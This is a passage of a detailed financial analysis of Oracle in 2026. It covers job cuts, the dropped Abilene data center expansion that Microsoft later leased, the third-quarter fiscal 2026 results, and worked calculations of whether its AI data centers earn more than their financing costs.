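The cuts look more useful when compared with Oracle's interest costs. Oracle pays severance once but saves the wages every year, and a saving of $5 billion a year is slightly more than the interest it recorded in fiscal 2026. That year included only about four months of interest on the $25 billion of bonds Oracle sold in February, and counting a full year would add nearly $1 billion. The saving would therefore cover most of a full year's interest on the debt Oracle had at the end of May. Alternatively, the saving would cover the interest on more than $70 billion of new debt, even at the 6.85 percent Oracle pays on the forty-year bonds it sold in February, though Oracle would still have to repay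 the principal.

Lower costs also reduce leverage, the ratio of debt to EBITDA, which rating agencies watch closely. A company with $130 billion of debt and $30 billion of EBITDA has a ratio of 4.3, the same as Ranganathan's figure for Oracle. Another $5 billion of EBITDA would lower it to 3.7 without any debt being repaid. For a company rated two steps above junk, the lower ratio may be a better reason to cut jobs than the cash saved.

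Some of the benefit appeared quickly. In June Oracle (2026) said that "operating efficiency actions" and higher revenue had raised its adjusted operating profit for March to May by 22 percent, but did not say how much each contributed. The calculation omits lost productivity and shortages of skilled staff, both of which Oracle lists in its annual report as risks of restructurings and hiring freezes. If the cuts weakened the software business, Oracle would lose some of the income it relies on to pay its lenders.

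### A shortage of cash or smaller teams

Management instead attributed its need for fewer people to AI coding tools. On the March call, Mike Sicilia, who runs Oracle jointly with Magouyrk, said the tools were "enabling smaller engineering teams to deliver more complete solutions", Gizmodo reported. According to CIO Dive, Oracle credited them with helping small teams build three applications for managing customer relations, one of which it used to launch a new company website. Oracle also disclosed that it was restructuring its product development teams because of the tools, and said it wanted to cut costs and build more software for particular industries.

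Sicilia had a reason to stress the tools, because he was trying to persuade investors that Oracle was an exception. They had been selling software shares since February for fear that AI would make software companies obsolete. His account could still be accurate. Oracle repeated it in June in its annual report, where it faces legal penalties for misleading investors. Oracle wrote that the use of AI across its operations has "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce," but did not give the number of jobs.

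The timing also suggests that a shortage of cash does not fully explain the job cuts. Oracle recorded $402 million of restructuring charges between June and August 2025, before it raised its spending forecast and before bond investors became alarmed. It was also not about to run out of money in the spring, since it ended May with $31.9 billion in cash and marketable securities and had not yet sold any of the $20 billion of ordinary shares it had authorized in February. The term "cash crunch" fits Oracle better if it means that the company wanted to borrow less and protect its credit rating.

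Coding tools cannot explain most of the cuts, though. Of the $1.8 billion charged under the plan by the end of May, $1.04 billion was for Oracle's three business segments: cloud and software, services, and hardware. The other $760 million was mainly severance for people outside those segments, presumably including developers and head-office staff. Even if all of that went to programmers, more than half of the charges came from the three segments. AI may also have reduced the need for people in sales or customer support, but the examples Sicilia gave were about writing software.

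The hiring slowdown is easier to explain by a need for cash. Oracle slowed hiring in its cloud division, and Magouyrk told investors a few days later that demand for AI infrastructure there exceeded supply. A company with more orders than it can fill would normally hire, unless its tools had improved very fast or it needed the money for something else. Oracle also says in its annual report that investments, including in its cloud infrastructure, offset some of the savings from the restructuring. One would expect this if Oracle were moving money from wages to data centers, although the wording is too general to show how much it moved.

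Constellation Research raised a third possibility, that Oracle was reducing its workforce after buying Cerner. Oracle's headcount in May was slightly below its level before the purchase, according to IANS's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs in a year, cites AI-driven workforce reductions* (2026), and Oracle Health was among the divisions that lost people. This would explain some of the cuts even if Oracle had built no data centers.

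These explanations can all be true at once. AI tools might determine which jobs Oracle can do without, while the cost of the data centers determines how quickly it cuts them. A list of the eliminated jobs could help separate the two by showing whether the cuts were concentrated in teams that had adopted the tools. Management's account would look stronger if those teams then released as much software as before, with no more faults or delays.

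Later hiring would also help explain why Oracle cut the jobs. If Oracle refills the same kinds of jobs once its cash flow turns positive, it probably cut them to save money. If its software business grows for several years without them, the tools are the better explanation. Oracle publishes its headcount by line of business every year, but it has not said how many of the 43,000 people in research and development write code.

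## March 2026: the abandoned expansion in Abilene, Texas

On Friday, 6 March 2026, the day after its story about job cuts at Oracle, Bloomberg reported in *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* that the two companies had dropped plans to enlarge the Stargate site in Abilene. Oracle called the coverage false, and Microsoft took the land three weeks later.

### What Oracle and OpenAI dropped

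Crusoe's eight-building campus in Abilene has a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. In mid-2025 the companies began discussing an expansion of the whole site to about 2.0 gigawatts, according to a Bloomberg story republished by Insurance Journal (2026). That September they announced that they might add another 600 megawatts nearby. They had a tentative plan for Oracle and OpenAI to lease the addition, but the talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's often-changing forecasts of its computing needs, and then failed.

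Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed the main point the same day. Sachin Katti, who runs its computing infrastructure, posted that OpenAI had considered expanding Abilene further but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations." A source told Reuters that another campus already under construction would supply the 600 megawatts (Babu and Singh, *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan, Bloomberg News reports*). Oracle's shares were up earlier in the day but closed 1.2 percent lower.

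Much of the confusion that followed came from mixing up three projects:

| Project | Size | Status after 6 March |
|---|---|---|
| The main Abilene campus | 1.2 gigawatts | Two buildings running, six under construction |
| The expansion next to it | 600 to 800 megawatts | Dropped before anyone signed a lease |
| Oracle's July 2025 agreement with OpenAI, covering sites in several states | 4.5 gigawatts | Unchanged |

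Bloomberg's story kept them separate and said that the 4.5-gigawatt agreement was on track, but some of the coverage based on it mixed them up. The Tom's Hardware headline *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled* gave the impression that the companies had abandoned the campus itself. Argus Media's *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026) described the Abilene site as having up to 5 gigawatts under development, about four times its real size, apparently because it placed the whole July agreement there.

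The main campus did not depend on the expansion, because its funding was already complete.

### Oracle's two rebuttals

Oracle replied on X on 9 March, calling the recent coverage of Abilene "false and incorrect." The company said it and Crusoe were "operating in lockstep", two buildings were fully operational, and the rest of the campus was on track. It also said it had finished leasing the 4.5 gigawatts it needed for OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026).

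Ed Ludlow, a reporter on the Bloomberg story, replied that Oracle and OpenAI "are not moving ahead with the planned expansion lease" and that the larger agreement remained on track. Both points had been in the original story, although Tom's Hardware called his reply a correction.

Oracle posted again on Tuesday, the day it published its quarterly results. It wrote that recent reports showed "a fundamental misunderstanding of how AI data centers are built and operated", and that any claim of a delay to the planned capacity in Abilene was inaccurate. A screenshot of a LinkedIn post, supposedly by an insider confirming the bad news, was also circulating on social media, but it was fake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*.

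Oracle did not deny in either post that it had dropped the expansion lease. The posts were a fair answer to headlines about a cancelled data center, but not to Bloomberg's story, whose central claim OpenAI had already confirmed. Oracle contradicted only the story's claim that its relations with Crusoe were strained, and on that point the public has only the companies' word against that of unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware suggested that the shareholder lawsuit over Oracle's disclosures helps explain why the company responded so forcefully.

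The statement about leasing was the most useful part of the rebuttal, because it meant that Oracle could meet its OpenAI contract without the extra land in Abilene. *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the sites by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, supports this. Oracle was to own the chips at four sites besides Abilene, in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan. The four sites' planned capacity totals 6.9 gigawatts, including power for cooling. In April 2026, however, none of them was running, and Epoch AI did not expect any to be complete before the end of 2028.

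### Is the main campus on schedule?

Whether Abilene was on schedule, as Oracle said, depends on which completion date is used. In May 2025 Lancium, which owns the land, gave a presentation showing all 1.2 gigawatts online by the end of that year, according to *How OpenAI Kills Oracle*, a piece in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At by a critic of AI spending. By March 2026 the expected date was the middle of 2026, according to *DC deals go short* (2026) in the trade magazine PFI. Later that month Crusoe, the developer, said the end of 2026, a year later than the date in Lancium's presentation.

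Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) tracks the buildings with satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements. The last column of the table gives the power available to the computers alone, so it is lower than the 1.2 gigawatts usually quoted for the campus, a figure that also covers cooling and other needs.

| Date | Buildings running | Basis | Power for computers |
|---|---|---|---|
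| September 2025 | 1 | Estimate | 103 megawatts |
| December 2025 | 2 | Estimate | 206 megawatts |
| May 2026 | 4 | Estimate | 412 megawatts |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | Statement by Oracle | 618 megawatts |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | Estimate | 824 megawatts |

The September figure is the most reliable. Magouyrk told analysts that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer, but he gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI assumes that those two took about as long to finish as an earlier building had, and its estimates have been too early before. In mid-April it counted four buildings as running, but five days later Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational in Abilene, the capacity of only two buildings. Epoch AI then moved its date for the other two of those four to late May.

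The campus therefore missed the mid-2026 date, but it will meet Crusoe's date if the last two buildings are running by the end of December. The delay also postpones Oracle's revenue from OpenAI.

### Microsoft takes the site

Crusoe had begun clearing land for the expansion in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026). Work was still under way when Oracle and OpenAI pulled out, leaving the developer without a tenant.

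Bloomberg reported that Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and began trying to recruit Meta as a tenant, so that the new buildings would use Nvidia chips rather than those of its rival AMD. Meta had agreed the month before to install 6 gigawatts of AMD equipment. Meta and Crusoe were still in talks when Bloomberg published its story.

Meta did not get the site. Bloomberg later reported that Microsoft had agreed to rent it, with a capacity of about 700 megawatts, according to Ben's Bites' *Microsoft agrees to a deal with Crusoe to lease a data center*. On 27 March, Crusoe (2026) announced a 900-megawatt campus for Microsoft next to the existing one, with two buildings and its own power plant. The new campus would bring the whole site to 2.1 gigawatts, slightly more than Oracle and OpenAI had discussed.

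The figures of 700 and 900 megawatts are compatible. Each building is designed to supply its computers with 336 megawatts, or 672 for the pair. The 900 megawatts is the output of the power plant, which also has to run the cooling.

Epoch AI expects Microsoft to fill the buildings with Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after the Blackwell chips in the main campus. If so, Nvidia will have its chips in the buildings, as it wanted, but with a different tenant. Epoch AI expects the first building to be running in September 2027 and the second in November, at a total cost of $25.5 billion.

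That cost is a rough figure. It works out to about $38 million per megawatt of computing power, the same rate as in Epoch AI's estimates for the main campus and another Stargate site nearby. Epoch AI seems to have applied one general rate to all three sites, whatever chips they use, so the figure is a poor guide to what Microsoft will pay.

The deal also made Microsoft a neighbor of OpenAI, of which it owned roughly 27 percent. Microsoft had once been OpenAI's only cloud provider. In *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*, O'Brien (2026) took the arrangement as a sign of how far the two companies had drifted apart.

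### Why OpenAI said no

On 9 March The Information reported that Oracle and OpenAI had made separate decisions, which most early coverage had treated as one. OpenAI had declined to take more space in Abilene several weeks earlier. Oracle still planned to expand the site for a different AI customer, and gave up only around the beginning of March. The two companies may therefore have had different reasons for their decisions.

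The best-supported reason for OpenAI's withdrawal is the wait for electricity. Oracle had pressed OpenAI to take six more buildings, but the power for them was at least a year away, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas*. Argus Media pointed out that adding 600 megawatts would have required new substations and large transformers, or a big power plant on the site. Crusoe's later announcement supports this explanation. Crusoe chose to build the plant and expects the first of Microsoft's buildings to have power in mid-2027, fifteen months after OpenAI's withdrawal became public.

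A related explanation is that OpenAI wanted to wait for Rubin chips, which Nvidia planned to ship in the second half of 2026. Tom's Hardware put Rubin's cost per token (the small unit of text a language model processes) at about a tenth of Blackwell's. It argued that an expansion filled with Blackwell chips would have been a generation out of date before it opened.

This explanation is incomplete, because a building that gets power in 2027 can be filled with Rubin chips, as Epoch AI expects Microsoft to do. It makes more sense given the other sites available to OpenAI. About 20 kilometers away, in Shackelford County, Vantage is building a much larger campus for Oracle and OpenAI. Epoch AI expects that campus to use Rubin chips too (*OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, 2026), and Vantage planned to hand over the first building in late 2026. OpenAI could expect newer chips there sooner than it could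 get any new chips at the Abilene expansion. It had little reason to sign for both sites unless it needed all that capacity, and its forecasts kept changing.

The winter outage is the weakest of the proposed causes. Early in 2026, cold weather damaged or disrupted some of the liquid-cooling equipment, and buildings in Abilene went offline for days. Bloomberg reported this as a source of friction between Oracle and Crusoe, separately from the reasons the talks had failed. Tom's Hardware then listed it alongside the financing as preceding the decision, which made it look like a cause. But both Oracle and OpenAI kept their eight buildings with Crusoe, and if The Information is right, Oracle still planned to expand with Crusoe after OpenAI had declined. Microsoft signed with Crusoe within weeks. At most, the outage may have made Oracle bargain harder over who would pay for any future outage.

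### Why Oracle gave up too

The wait for power explains Oracle's decision less well. Oracle already knew about the wait when it was planning to expand for another customer, although that customer may have lost patience, as OpenAI had. The other possible reason is money, which Bloomberg had cited from the start.

More evidence came on 23 April, when the Wall Street Journal reported that banks, including JPMorgan, were struggling to sell billions of dollars of loans for data centers leased to Oracle. Banks usually sell most of a very large loan to other lenders. Those lenders limit how much they will risk on any one company, and many had reached their limit for Oracle. Some were avoiding new projects with Oracle as the tenant, which pushed developers such as Crusoe toward Microsoft, according to the summary in Benzinga's *Why Oracle's AI Spending Spree Has Wall Street On Edge*. Oracle responded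 that its projects were on schedule and its funding sources were diversified.

A lender can reach such a limit without thinking that Oracle is likely to default. The loans went to different developers, but they all depended on Oracle as the tenant. Such limits also explain how Oracle could attract record orders for its own bonds in February and still have trouble a few weeks later. Bonds and construction loans draw partly on different lenders, and Crusoe, not Oracle, needed the loan in Abilene.

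A rough calculation gives an idea of the sums. The main campus's eight buildings were to cost $1.4 billion each, or $11.2 billion for 824 megawatts of computing. At that rate:

$11.2 billion × 672 ÷ 824 = about $9 billion

Crusoe would have had to raise this $9 billion. If Epoch AI's total of $25.5 billion is about right, the remaining $16 billion or so would have gone mainly on chips, which Oracle would have had to buy itself unless the customer funded them. That $16 billion is about a third of Oracle's forecast capital expenditure for fiscal 2026, and Oracle did not expect to sell more bonds that year. Morgan Stanley's credit analysts thought Oracle would need more than $100 billion of further funding through 2027 and early 2028, even without this project.

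Oracle had good reasons to hold back, but they don't show that it was unable to pay. It might have found lenders at a higher interest rate and decided that the project was no longer worth it, or preferred to save its borrowing for sites where OpenAI had already committed. Where's Your Ed At took the Journal's report to mean that Microsoft got the site because lenders were uneasy about Oracle. This may be true of the last step, but OpenAI had already turned the site down. Neither Oracle nor Crusoe has published the terms that banks offered Crusoe with Oracle as the tenant, which would help settle the matter.

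Microsoft's lease also does not show whether lenders to the new campus would have lent on Oracle's promise. They can rely on Microsoft, which has far less debt for its size than Oracle.

### What Microsoft's interest means for Oracle

The lease is better evidence about demand. Two of the largest technology companies considered the site, and one of them leased it within three weeks, even though it would have no power for more than a year. Crusoe would probably have struggled to fill it if AI companies had been cutting back in March 2026. *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta signed for about 1.6 gigawatts at two other Crusoe sites in June. The Information had also concluded that demand for AI computing was not cooling.

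This is mildly reassuring about Oracle's chances of finding new tenants if OpenAI stopped paying. In the spring of 2026, at least, other companies wanted space in west Texas and could afford it. But OpenAI was still expanding elsewhere at the time. If it ever had to break its contract with Oracle, it would probably cut its other orders too, and Oracle would be looking for tenants while a lot of other space came onto the market.

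Microsoft also got bare land, where Crusoe could design the buildings for the next generation of chips. A company replacing OpenAI on the main campus would rent Blackwell chips that Oracle had already paid for, and it would expect a discount if newer chips were much cheaper to run.

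## 10 March 2026: strong results and a question about returns

On 10 March 2026, after several days of bad press about job cuts and Abilene, Oracle reported better results than analysts had expected for the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (December to February). Revenue was $17.2 billion, compared with a forecast of $16.89 billion, and adjusted earnings were $1.79 a share, compared with a forecast of $1.70 (Associated Press, 2026). On the conference call later that day, an analyst asked whether the AI data centers would earn enough to justify the cost of building and financing them.

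### The third-quarter results

Cloud infrastructure accounted for nearly three-quarters of revenue growth. The table compares the quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, using the accounts Oracle published with its results.

| | December 2024 to February 2025 | December 2025 to February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $14.1 billion | $17.2 billion | +22% |
| Cloud infrastructure revenue | $2.7 billion | $4.9 billion | +84% |
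| Cloud application revenue | $3.6 billion | $4.0 billion | +13% |
| Software revenue | $5.9 billion | $6.1 billion | +3% |
| Direct costs of cloud and software | $2.9 billion | $4.8 billion | +66% |
| Adjusted operating profit | $6.2 billion | $7.4 billion | +19% |
| Interest | $0.9 billion | $1.2 billion | +32% |

The adjusted figures leave out share-based pay, restructuring charges and some costs of past acquisitions. Oracle said this was the first quarter in over 15 years in which adjusted earnings per share and revenue excluding acquisitions both grew by at least 20 percent. That was true in dollars, but a weak dollar had inflated Oracle's foreign sales. At constant exchange rates, revenue grew 18 percent and adjusted earnings per share grew 16 percent.

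The contracted backlog reached $553 billion, more than four times its level a year earlier. It had grown by $29 billion since November, compared with $68 billion in the previous quarter.

Free cash flow over the previous twelve months was:

$23.5 billion − $48.3 billion = −$24.7 billion (from unrounded figures)

Free cash flow had been positive a year earlier, at $5.8 billion. Oracle's cash from operations had since grown by 13 percent, so the whole decline came from capital expenditure, which had more than tripled. Oracle kept its forecast of $50 billion in capital expenditure for fiscal 2026. It had spent $39.2 billion in the first nine months, an average of about $13.1 billion a quarter. The forecast left $10.8 billion for the final quarter, but Oracle went on to spend about $16.5 billion.

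Oracle's bonds and other borrowings came to $134.6 billion at the end of February, up from the $108.1 billion reported in its filing for the quarter that ended in November. Most of the increase came from the $25 billion of bonds it sold in February. Much of the money was still unspent. Oracle held $39.1 billion in cash and marketable securities, so its debt minus cash was about $95 billion, up from $81 billion in May 2025. The quarter included only about a month of interest on the new bonds.

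Oracle raised its fiscal 2027 revenue forecast to $90 billion, $23 billion more than it expected for fiscal 2026. The rest of the company was adding about $2 billion of revenue a year. If that continued, cloud infrastructure revenue would have to grow from about $18 billion to nearly $40 billion in a single year to meet the forecast, up from the $32 billion Oracle had forecast in September. Oracle said that demand for AI computing was growing faster than supply and that some of the largest buyers, which it did not name, had recently become much stronger financially. It expected to "comfortably meet and likely exceed" its growth forecasts.

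### Moerdler's question

Mark Moerdler of Bernstein asked whether the AI data centers create value after accounting for Oracle's costs of building them and raising the capital.

Investors usually answer such a question with the return on invested capital:

return on invested capital = yearly operating profit after tax ÷ money invested

A project creates value if this return is higher than what lenders and shareholders require. Gross margin alone is not enough to determine this, because it does not depend on how much the company invested. Suppose two data centers each bring in $100 million a year at a gross margin of 35 percent, for a gross profit of $35 million each. If Oracle invested $200 million in one and $400 million in the other, the first earns 17.5 percent a year on the investment and the second 8.75 percent, before overheads and tax.

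### Magouyrk's answer

Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, replied with a series of margins and gave no return on capital.

He started with the AI chips. Oracle expected to earn a gross margin of 30 to 40 percent on them, and the margin on capacity delivered that quarter was 32 percent. Futurum Research's *Oracle Q3 FY 2026 Earnings Driven by OCI AI Infrastructure Demand* (2026) lists how management hoped to raise the margin: cheaper delivery, more efficient networks, better use of hardware and lower power costs.

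Customers who rent AI chips also need other services, such as ordinary computing, storage and security. Magouyrk put these at 10 to 20 percent of what customers spend in an AI data center, and they earn higher margins than the chips. If they earned an illustrative 60 percent, combining them with chips at 32 percent would give the whole data center a margin of 35 to 38 percent. These services therefore raise the overall margin, but it still depends mostly on the chips.

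Magouyrk then said that Oracle earned a margin of 60 to 80 percent on its databases in other companies' clouds. Oracle installs its database inside the data centers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so that their customers can use it without moving their data to OCI. Revenue from this business had grown by 531 percent in a year, although Gerut (2026) noted in *Oracle blows investors away with 22% ‘hyper growth’* that Oracle did not give the amount. The business is a good reason to expect OCI as a whole to become more profitable, and its profits could help Oracle pay its lenders. But it does not make a data center full of OpenAI's chips a better investment, because Oracle could sell databases in Amazon's cloud without building anything in Abilene.

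In the last part of the answer, on construction, Magouyrk used a data center with four halls to explain why Oracle's current profits understate what its finished sites earn. Oracle incurs costs at a site before every hall has a paying customer, so revenue from the first halls has to cover some of the costs of the others.

The effect can be large. In the following example, which does not use Oracle's figures, each open hall brings in $100 million a quarter and costs $68 million to run, while each unopened hall costs $10 million:

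| Halls open | Revenue | Costs | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $98 million | 2% |
| 2 | $200 million | $156 million | 22% |
| 3 | $300 million | $214 million | 29% |
| 4 | $400 million | $272 million | 32% |

In this example, each open hall earns 32 percent, but the whole site earns that only when all four are open. A company that keeps starting new sites could therefore report poor margins for years, even if every site went as planned. Magouyrk called this the "only drag on profitability" during the company's rapid growth. Late halls also hurt margins, because they add costs without adding revenue. Magouyrk said that Oracle had delivered more than 400 megawatts to customers in the quarter, 90 percent of it on or ahead of schedule.

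This is a sound explanation of why margins can be low for a time, but a calculation of the return on a site would still have to include the costs of unopened halls. Investors can check the explanation later. If construction is the only drag, Oracle's margins should rise once it has more finished capacity relative to what it is building.

### What the accounts show about the margins

Oracle's accounts allow a rough check on Magouyrk's figures. Compared with a year earlier, cloud and software revenue was $2.9 billion higher and the direct costs were $1.9 billion higher:

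($2.9 billion − $1.9 billion) ÷ $2.9 billion = about 35 percent

That looks like the middle of his range, but about $0.7 billion of the added revenue came from applications and software, which usually cost little to provide. If they had cost nothing, the entire $1.9 billion in costs would apply to the $2.2 billion of added infrastructure revenue, leaving a margin of only about 15 percent. The true margin on that revenue is probably between 15 and 35 percent.

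A result in that range is consistent with finished capacity earning 32 percent while halls under construction reduced the total, but also with finished capacity earning less than Magouyrk said. Outsiders cannot tell which is right because Oracle does not separate the costs of finished and unfinished sites in these accounts.

Magouyrk also said it was unprecedented to invest so much so quickly "while also increasing profitability". Profits rose in dollars. As a share of revenue, operating profit under standard accounting rules rose from 31 to 32 percent, but only because of a smaller yearly charge for past acquisitions. The adjusted operating margin, which excludes that charge, fell from 44 to 43 percent. That is a small decline for a company whose cloud infrastructure business had nearly doubled in a year. Oracle limited the decline partly by spending 3 percent less on sales and marketing,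 before the large job cuts at the end of March.

Futurum Research took a favorable view of Magouyrk's answer. Its analysts concluded that Oracle's main risk was how quickly it could build rather than a lack of demand, and that margins should improve as construction slows relative to the size of the business. They did not compare the margins with the cost of Oracle's capital. Futurum discloses that it works or has worked with many technology companies, including those in the article.

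### Customers who pay for the chips

Oracle also responded to worries about its spending by pointing to contracts in which customers fund the capacity. Magouyrk said that Oracle had signed more than $29 billion of these contracts since the previous quarter, and that they let it keep expanding "without any negative cash flow".

If a customer pays in advance, Oracle uses the money to buy the chips and owns them. Its capital expenditure still rises, but so does the cash coming in from customers, and Oracle needs to borrow less. In later years, Oracle has to provide computing that the customer has already paid for. A large prepayment therefore raises free cash flow at the start of a contract and lowers it toward the end.

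If the customer supplies its own chips, their cost does not appear in Oracle's capital expenditure. Oracle charges for housing, powering and operating the chips, so it should earn less revenue per megawatt. It could still earn a better return, because it has invested far less money. This is the most direct way for Oracle to improve its answer to Moerdler's question without raising its margins.

Kehring, Oracle's principal financial officer, called the change an "uncoupling of CapEx with capital requirements from Oracle". He meant that Oracle's capital expenditure (CapEx) would no longer show how much money it has to raise. He had a good point, because a company that spends $20 billion of its customers' money on chips is in a much better position than one that borrows the $20 billion, although both report the same capital expenditure.

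However, when an analyst asked how much Oracle would spend in fiscal 2027, Kehring declined to give a forecast and said the company would discuss it at the end of the fiscal year. Investors therefore had a forecast of $90 billion in revenue but not of the spending needed to earn it. To judge Kehring's claim, they needed to know both the total capital expenditure and how much of it customers would fund.

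Oracle's press release described the arrangement more cautiously than Magouyrk did on the call. It said that most of the increase in the backlog came from AI contracts for which Oracle did not expect to raise additional money. Under those contracts, customers would prepay for or supply "most of the equipment", which leaves some for Oracle to buy. Oracle would also normally still owe rent on the building, which is not part of the equipment.

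Even if customers funded all $29 billion of the new contracts, that was only about 5 percent of the backlog. Oracle's statement did not cover the contracts it had signed earlier, including most of the OpenAI contract, and those were the reason it had planned to raise $50 billion.

Oracle's accounts showed little sign of the customers' money at that point. Short-term deferred revenue, which is money customers have paid for services due within a year, was $9.9 billion in both November and February. The contracts were new, so customers may have agreed to pay later, or Oracle may have recorded some payments elsewhere. Oracle later reported $75 billion of hardware, which suggests that the arrangement was spreading, although that figure is not directly comparable with the $29 billion of contracts.

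### How investors reacted

Oracle's shares rose nearly 10 percent in after-hours trading on 10 March and were up about 9 percent the next day. They had lost about 20 percent since the start of the year, so the rise recovered less than half of the loss. The higher share price also meant Oracle would need to issue fewer new shares to raise the $20 billion remaining from its February plan.

The price of insuring Oracle's debt fell to about 152 basis points, so bond investors were evidently relieved. But it was still above the 141 basis points reached after the December results, and nearly three times the price for an index of investment-grade North American companies. That index stood at 55 basis points on 9 March, a day when the war with Iran had briefly pushed it to its highest level since May, according to Bloomberg's *US Credit Markets Rally After Trump Says War Could End Soon* (2026).

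S&P Global's *What Do Credit Default Swaps in the Technology Sector Signal* (2026), published eight days before the results, attributed rising swap prices in the technology industry to a demand for more compensation for risk. A high price for Oracle's swaps therefore does not mean that investors expected the company to default soon. S&P's credit indices were near historically low levels at the time, so the worry was about particular companies rather than corporate debt in general.

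Before the results came out, Melissa Otto, head of research at S&P Global's Visible Alpha, told Gerut about her reservations. She said fast-growing companies often accept lower profits for a time, but investors want to see evidence along the way in revenue growth, wider margins and the return on invested capital. Oracle did well on revenue growth and had a mixed quarter on margins, but Magouyrk had given investors no figure for the return on invested capital.

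Otto was also worried about the debt. She said that the balance sheets and cash positions of the hyperscalers were "very good with the exception of Oracle". She put Oracle's debt at three to four times its equity, depending on the definition, and called this "pretty significant leverage". (Equity is what remains for shareholders after subtracting everything a company owes from its assets.) The new accounts supported her figure:

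$134.6 billion of debt ÷ $39.1 billion of equity = 3.4

This ratio had improved since May 2025, when it was 4.4. Oracle had added $42 billion of debt, but its equity had nearly doubled, mainly because of profits and the sale of preferred stock. The improvement is only partly reassuring for lenders, because Oracle has to pay them in cash. Its debt had grown by 45 percent in nine months, while the cash its operations produced in a year had grown by only 13 percent.

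## Do the data centers earn more than they cost to finance?

Magouyrk answered Moerdler's question in March with gross margins of 30 to 40 percent, which are little help in judging whether a site earns more than its financing costs. A model project that Oracle showed investors in October 2025 and a return figure it published from June 2026 are more useful. If Oracle's assumptions hold, a finished site earns clearly more than the interest on the money invested in it. The result depends mostly on how many years customers pay full price.

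### What the gross margin counts

Oracle calculates the gross margin on an AI data center by deducting rent, electricity, site staff and depreciation from revenue. Depreciation spreads the purchase price of the chips over the years Oracle expects to use them. Gross margin does not deduct interest, overheads or tax. Magouyrk's 32 percent covered only delivered capacity, so it also leaves out equipment and buildings that no customer is using yet.

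The model project brings in $10 billion a year for six years. Oracle spends $570 million before the first revenue arrives and $6.4 billion a year after that, according to Magouyrk's *Financial Analyst Meeting* slides (2025). Over the six years it keeps $21 billion of the $60 billion, a gross margin of 35 percent. About 65 percent of the costs, or $25 billion, is presumably for computing equipment, and the rest for land, buildings and power. The investment bank William Blair similarly estimated that one gigawatt of AI capacity has a capital cost of about $25 billion and yearly revenue of $10 billion, according to CRN's *How Oracle Is Differentiating For The Agentic AI Era*.

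The $570 million equals only about a month of the project's later costs, so the model allows for almost no idle time. Oracle says it cut the time from delivery of the server racks to first revenue by 60 percent in several months (Oracle, 2026), and by September OpenAI was accepting new capacity in Abilene within 24 hours. But faster installation doesn't help when a site is waiting for power, permits or a finished building.

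### An illustrative site

The following example is an illustration and does not describe an actual Oracle site. Oracle buys $10 billion of equipment, which brings in $4 billion a year, the same proportion as in William Blair's estimate. At a gross margin of 32 percent:

$4 billion × 32 percent = $1.28 billion

If Oracle borrowed the whole $10 billion, the first year would look like this:

| Interest rate | Interest | Left before overheads and tax |
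|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | $0.55 billion | $0.73 billion |
| 8.5% | $0.85 billion | $0.43 billion |

The higher rate is slightly above the 7 to 8 percent that Oracle's bonds yielded in August 2026, according to Ranganathan. Using the higher rate instead of the lower one reduces what remains by about 40 percent, although the gross margin is the same in both rows.

The table assumes that Oracle writes off the equipment over six years, or $1.67 billion a year. Rent, power and other running costs then come to $1.05 billion. Changing only the write-off period gives:

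| Write-off period | Gross margin | Left after 5.5% interest | Left after 8.5% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 11% | −$0.10 billion | −$0.40 billion |
| 5 years | 24% | $0.40 billion | $0.10 billion |
| 6 years | 32% | $0.73 billion | $0.43 billion |
| 8 years | 42% | $1.15 billion | $0.85 billion |

The write-off period is an accounting estimate, and changing it neither brings in nor uses cash. The cash the data centers earn depends on how long customers will pay to use the chips. If Oracle wrote the chips off over six years but customers stopped paying for them after four, it would report healthy profits at first and then a large loss.

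To see the effect of a delay, we have to add up the cash over the equipment's whole life. The next table shows what is left at the end, before overheads and tax, if Oracle uses all the cash from the site to repay the $10 billion and pays no rent until customers can move in. In the middle columns, customers still pay for six full years after a delay. In the last two columns, the chips are obsolete six years after Oracle buys them, so a delay also shortens the time they earn money.

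| Delay before revenue starts | Six full years, 5.5% | Six full years, 8.5% | Obsolete after six years, 5.5% | Obsolete after six years, 8.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.3 billion | $5.4 billion | $6.3 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 6 months | $6.0 billion | $4.7 billion | $4.5 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 12 months | $5.6 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.1 billion |

An extra year of interest costs fairly little, but a lost year of revenue removes more than half of the surplus at the lower rate. Oracle can limit this risk by ordering chips only when a building is nearly ready and by asking customers to supply or prepay for them.

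### Long leases and short customer contracts

The example so far covers only the period of the customer's contract. Oracle's leases run 15 to 19 years and its customer deals run up to five, so it will need a second and probably a third round of customers for each building. S&P's Chang, who called this mismatch a key risk, told Ranganathan that one has to assume AI demand several years from now will be at least as strong as it is today.

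In the example, a five-year contract would repay the equipment with interest if revenue started on time, and leave $3.4 billion at the lower rate or $2.4 billion at the higher one. But if $0.6 billion of the yearly running costs is rent, Oracle would still owe $6 billion on a 15-year lease or $8.4 billion on a 19-year lease when the contract ended. If the building then stood empty, that rent would exceed the money left from the contract. The $0.6 billion is roughly what Oracle's $260 billion of lease commitments would come to each year for a site of this size, if they cover about 10 gigawatts and run for 17 years on average.

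It is more likely that Oracle would find another customer at a different price. This is what the same five-year-old chips would earn in year six:

| New price compared with the old | Revenue | Cash left after running costs | Gross profit after depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
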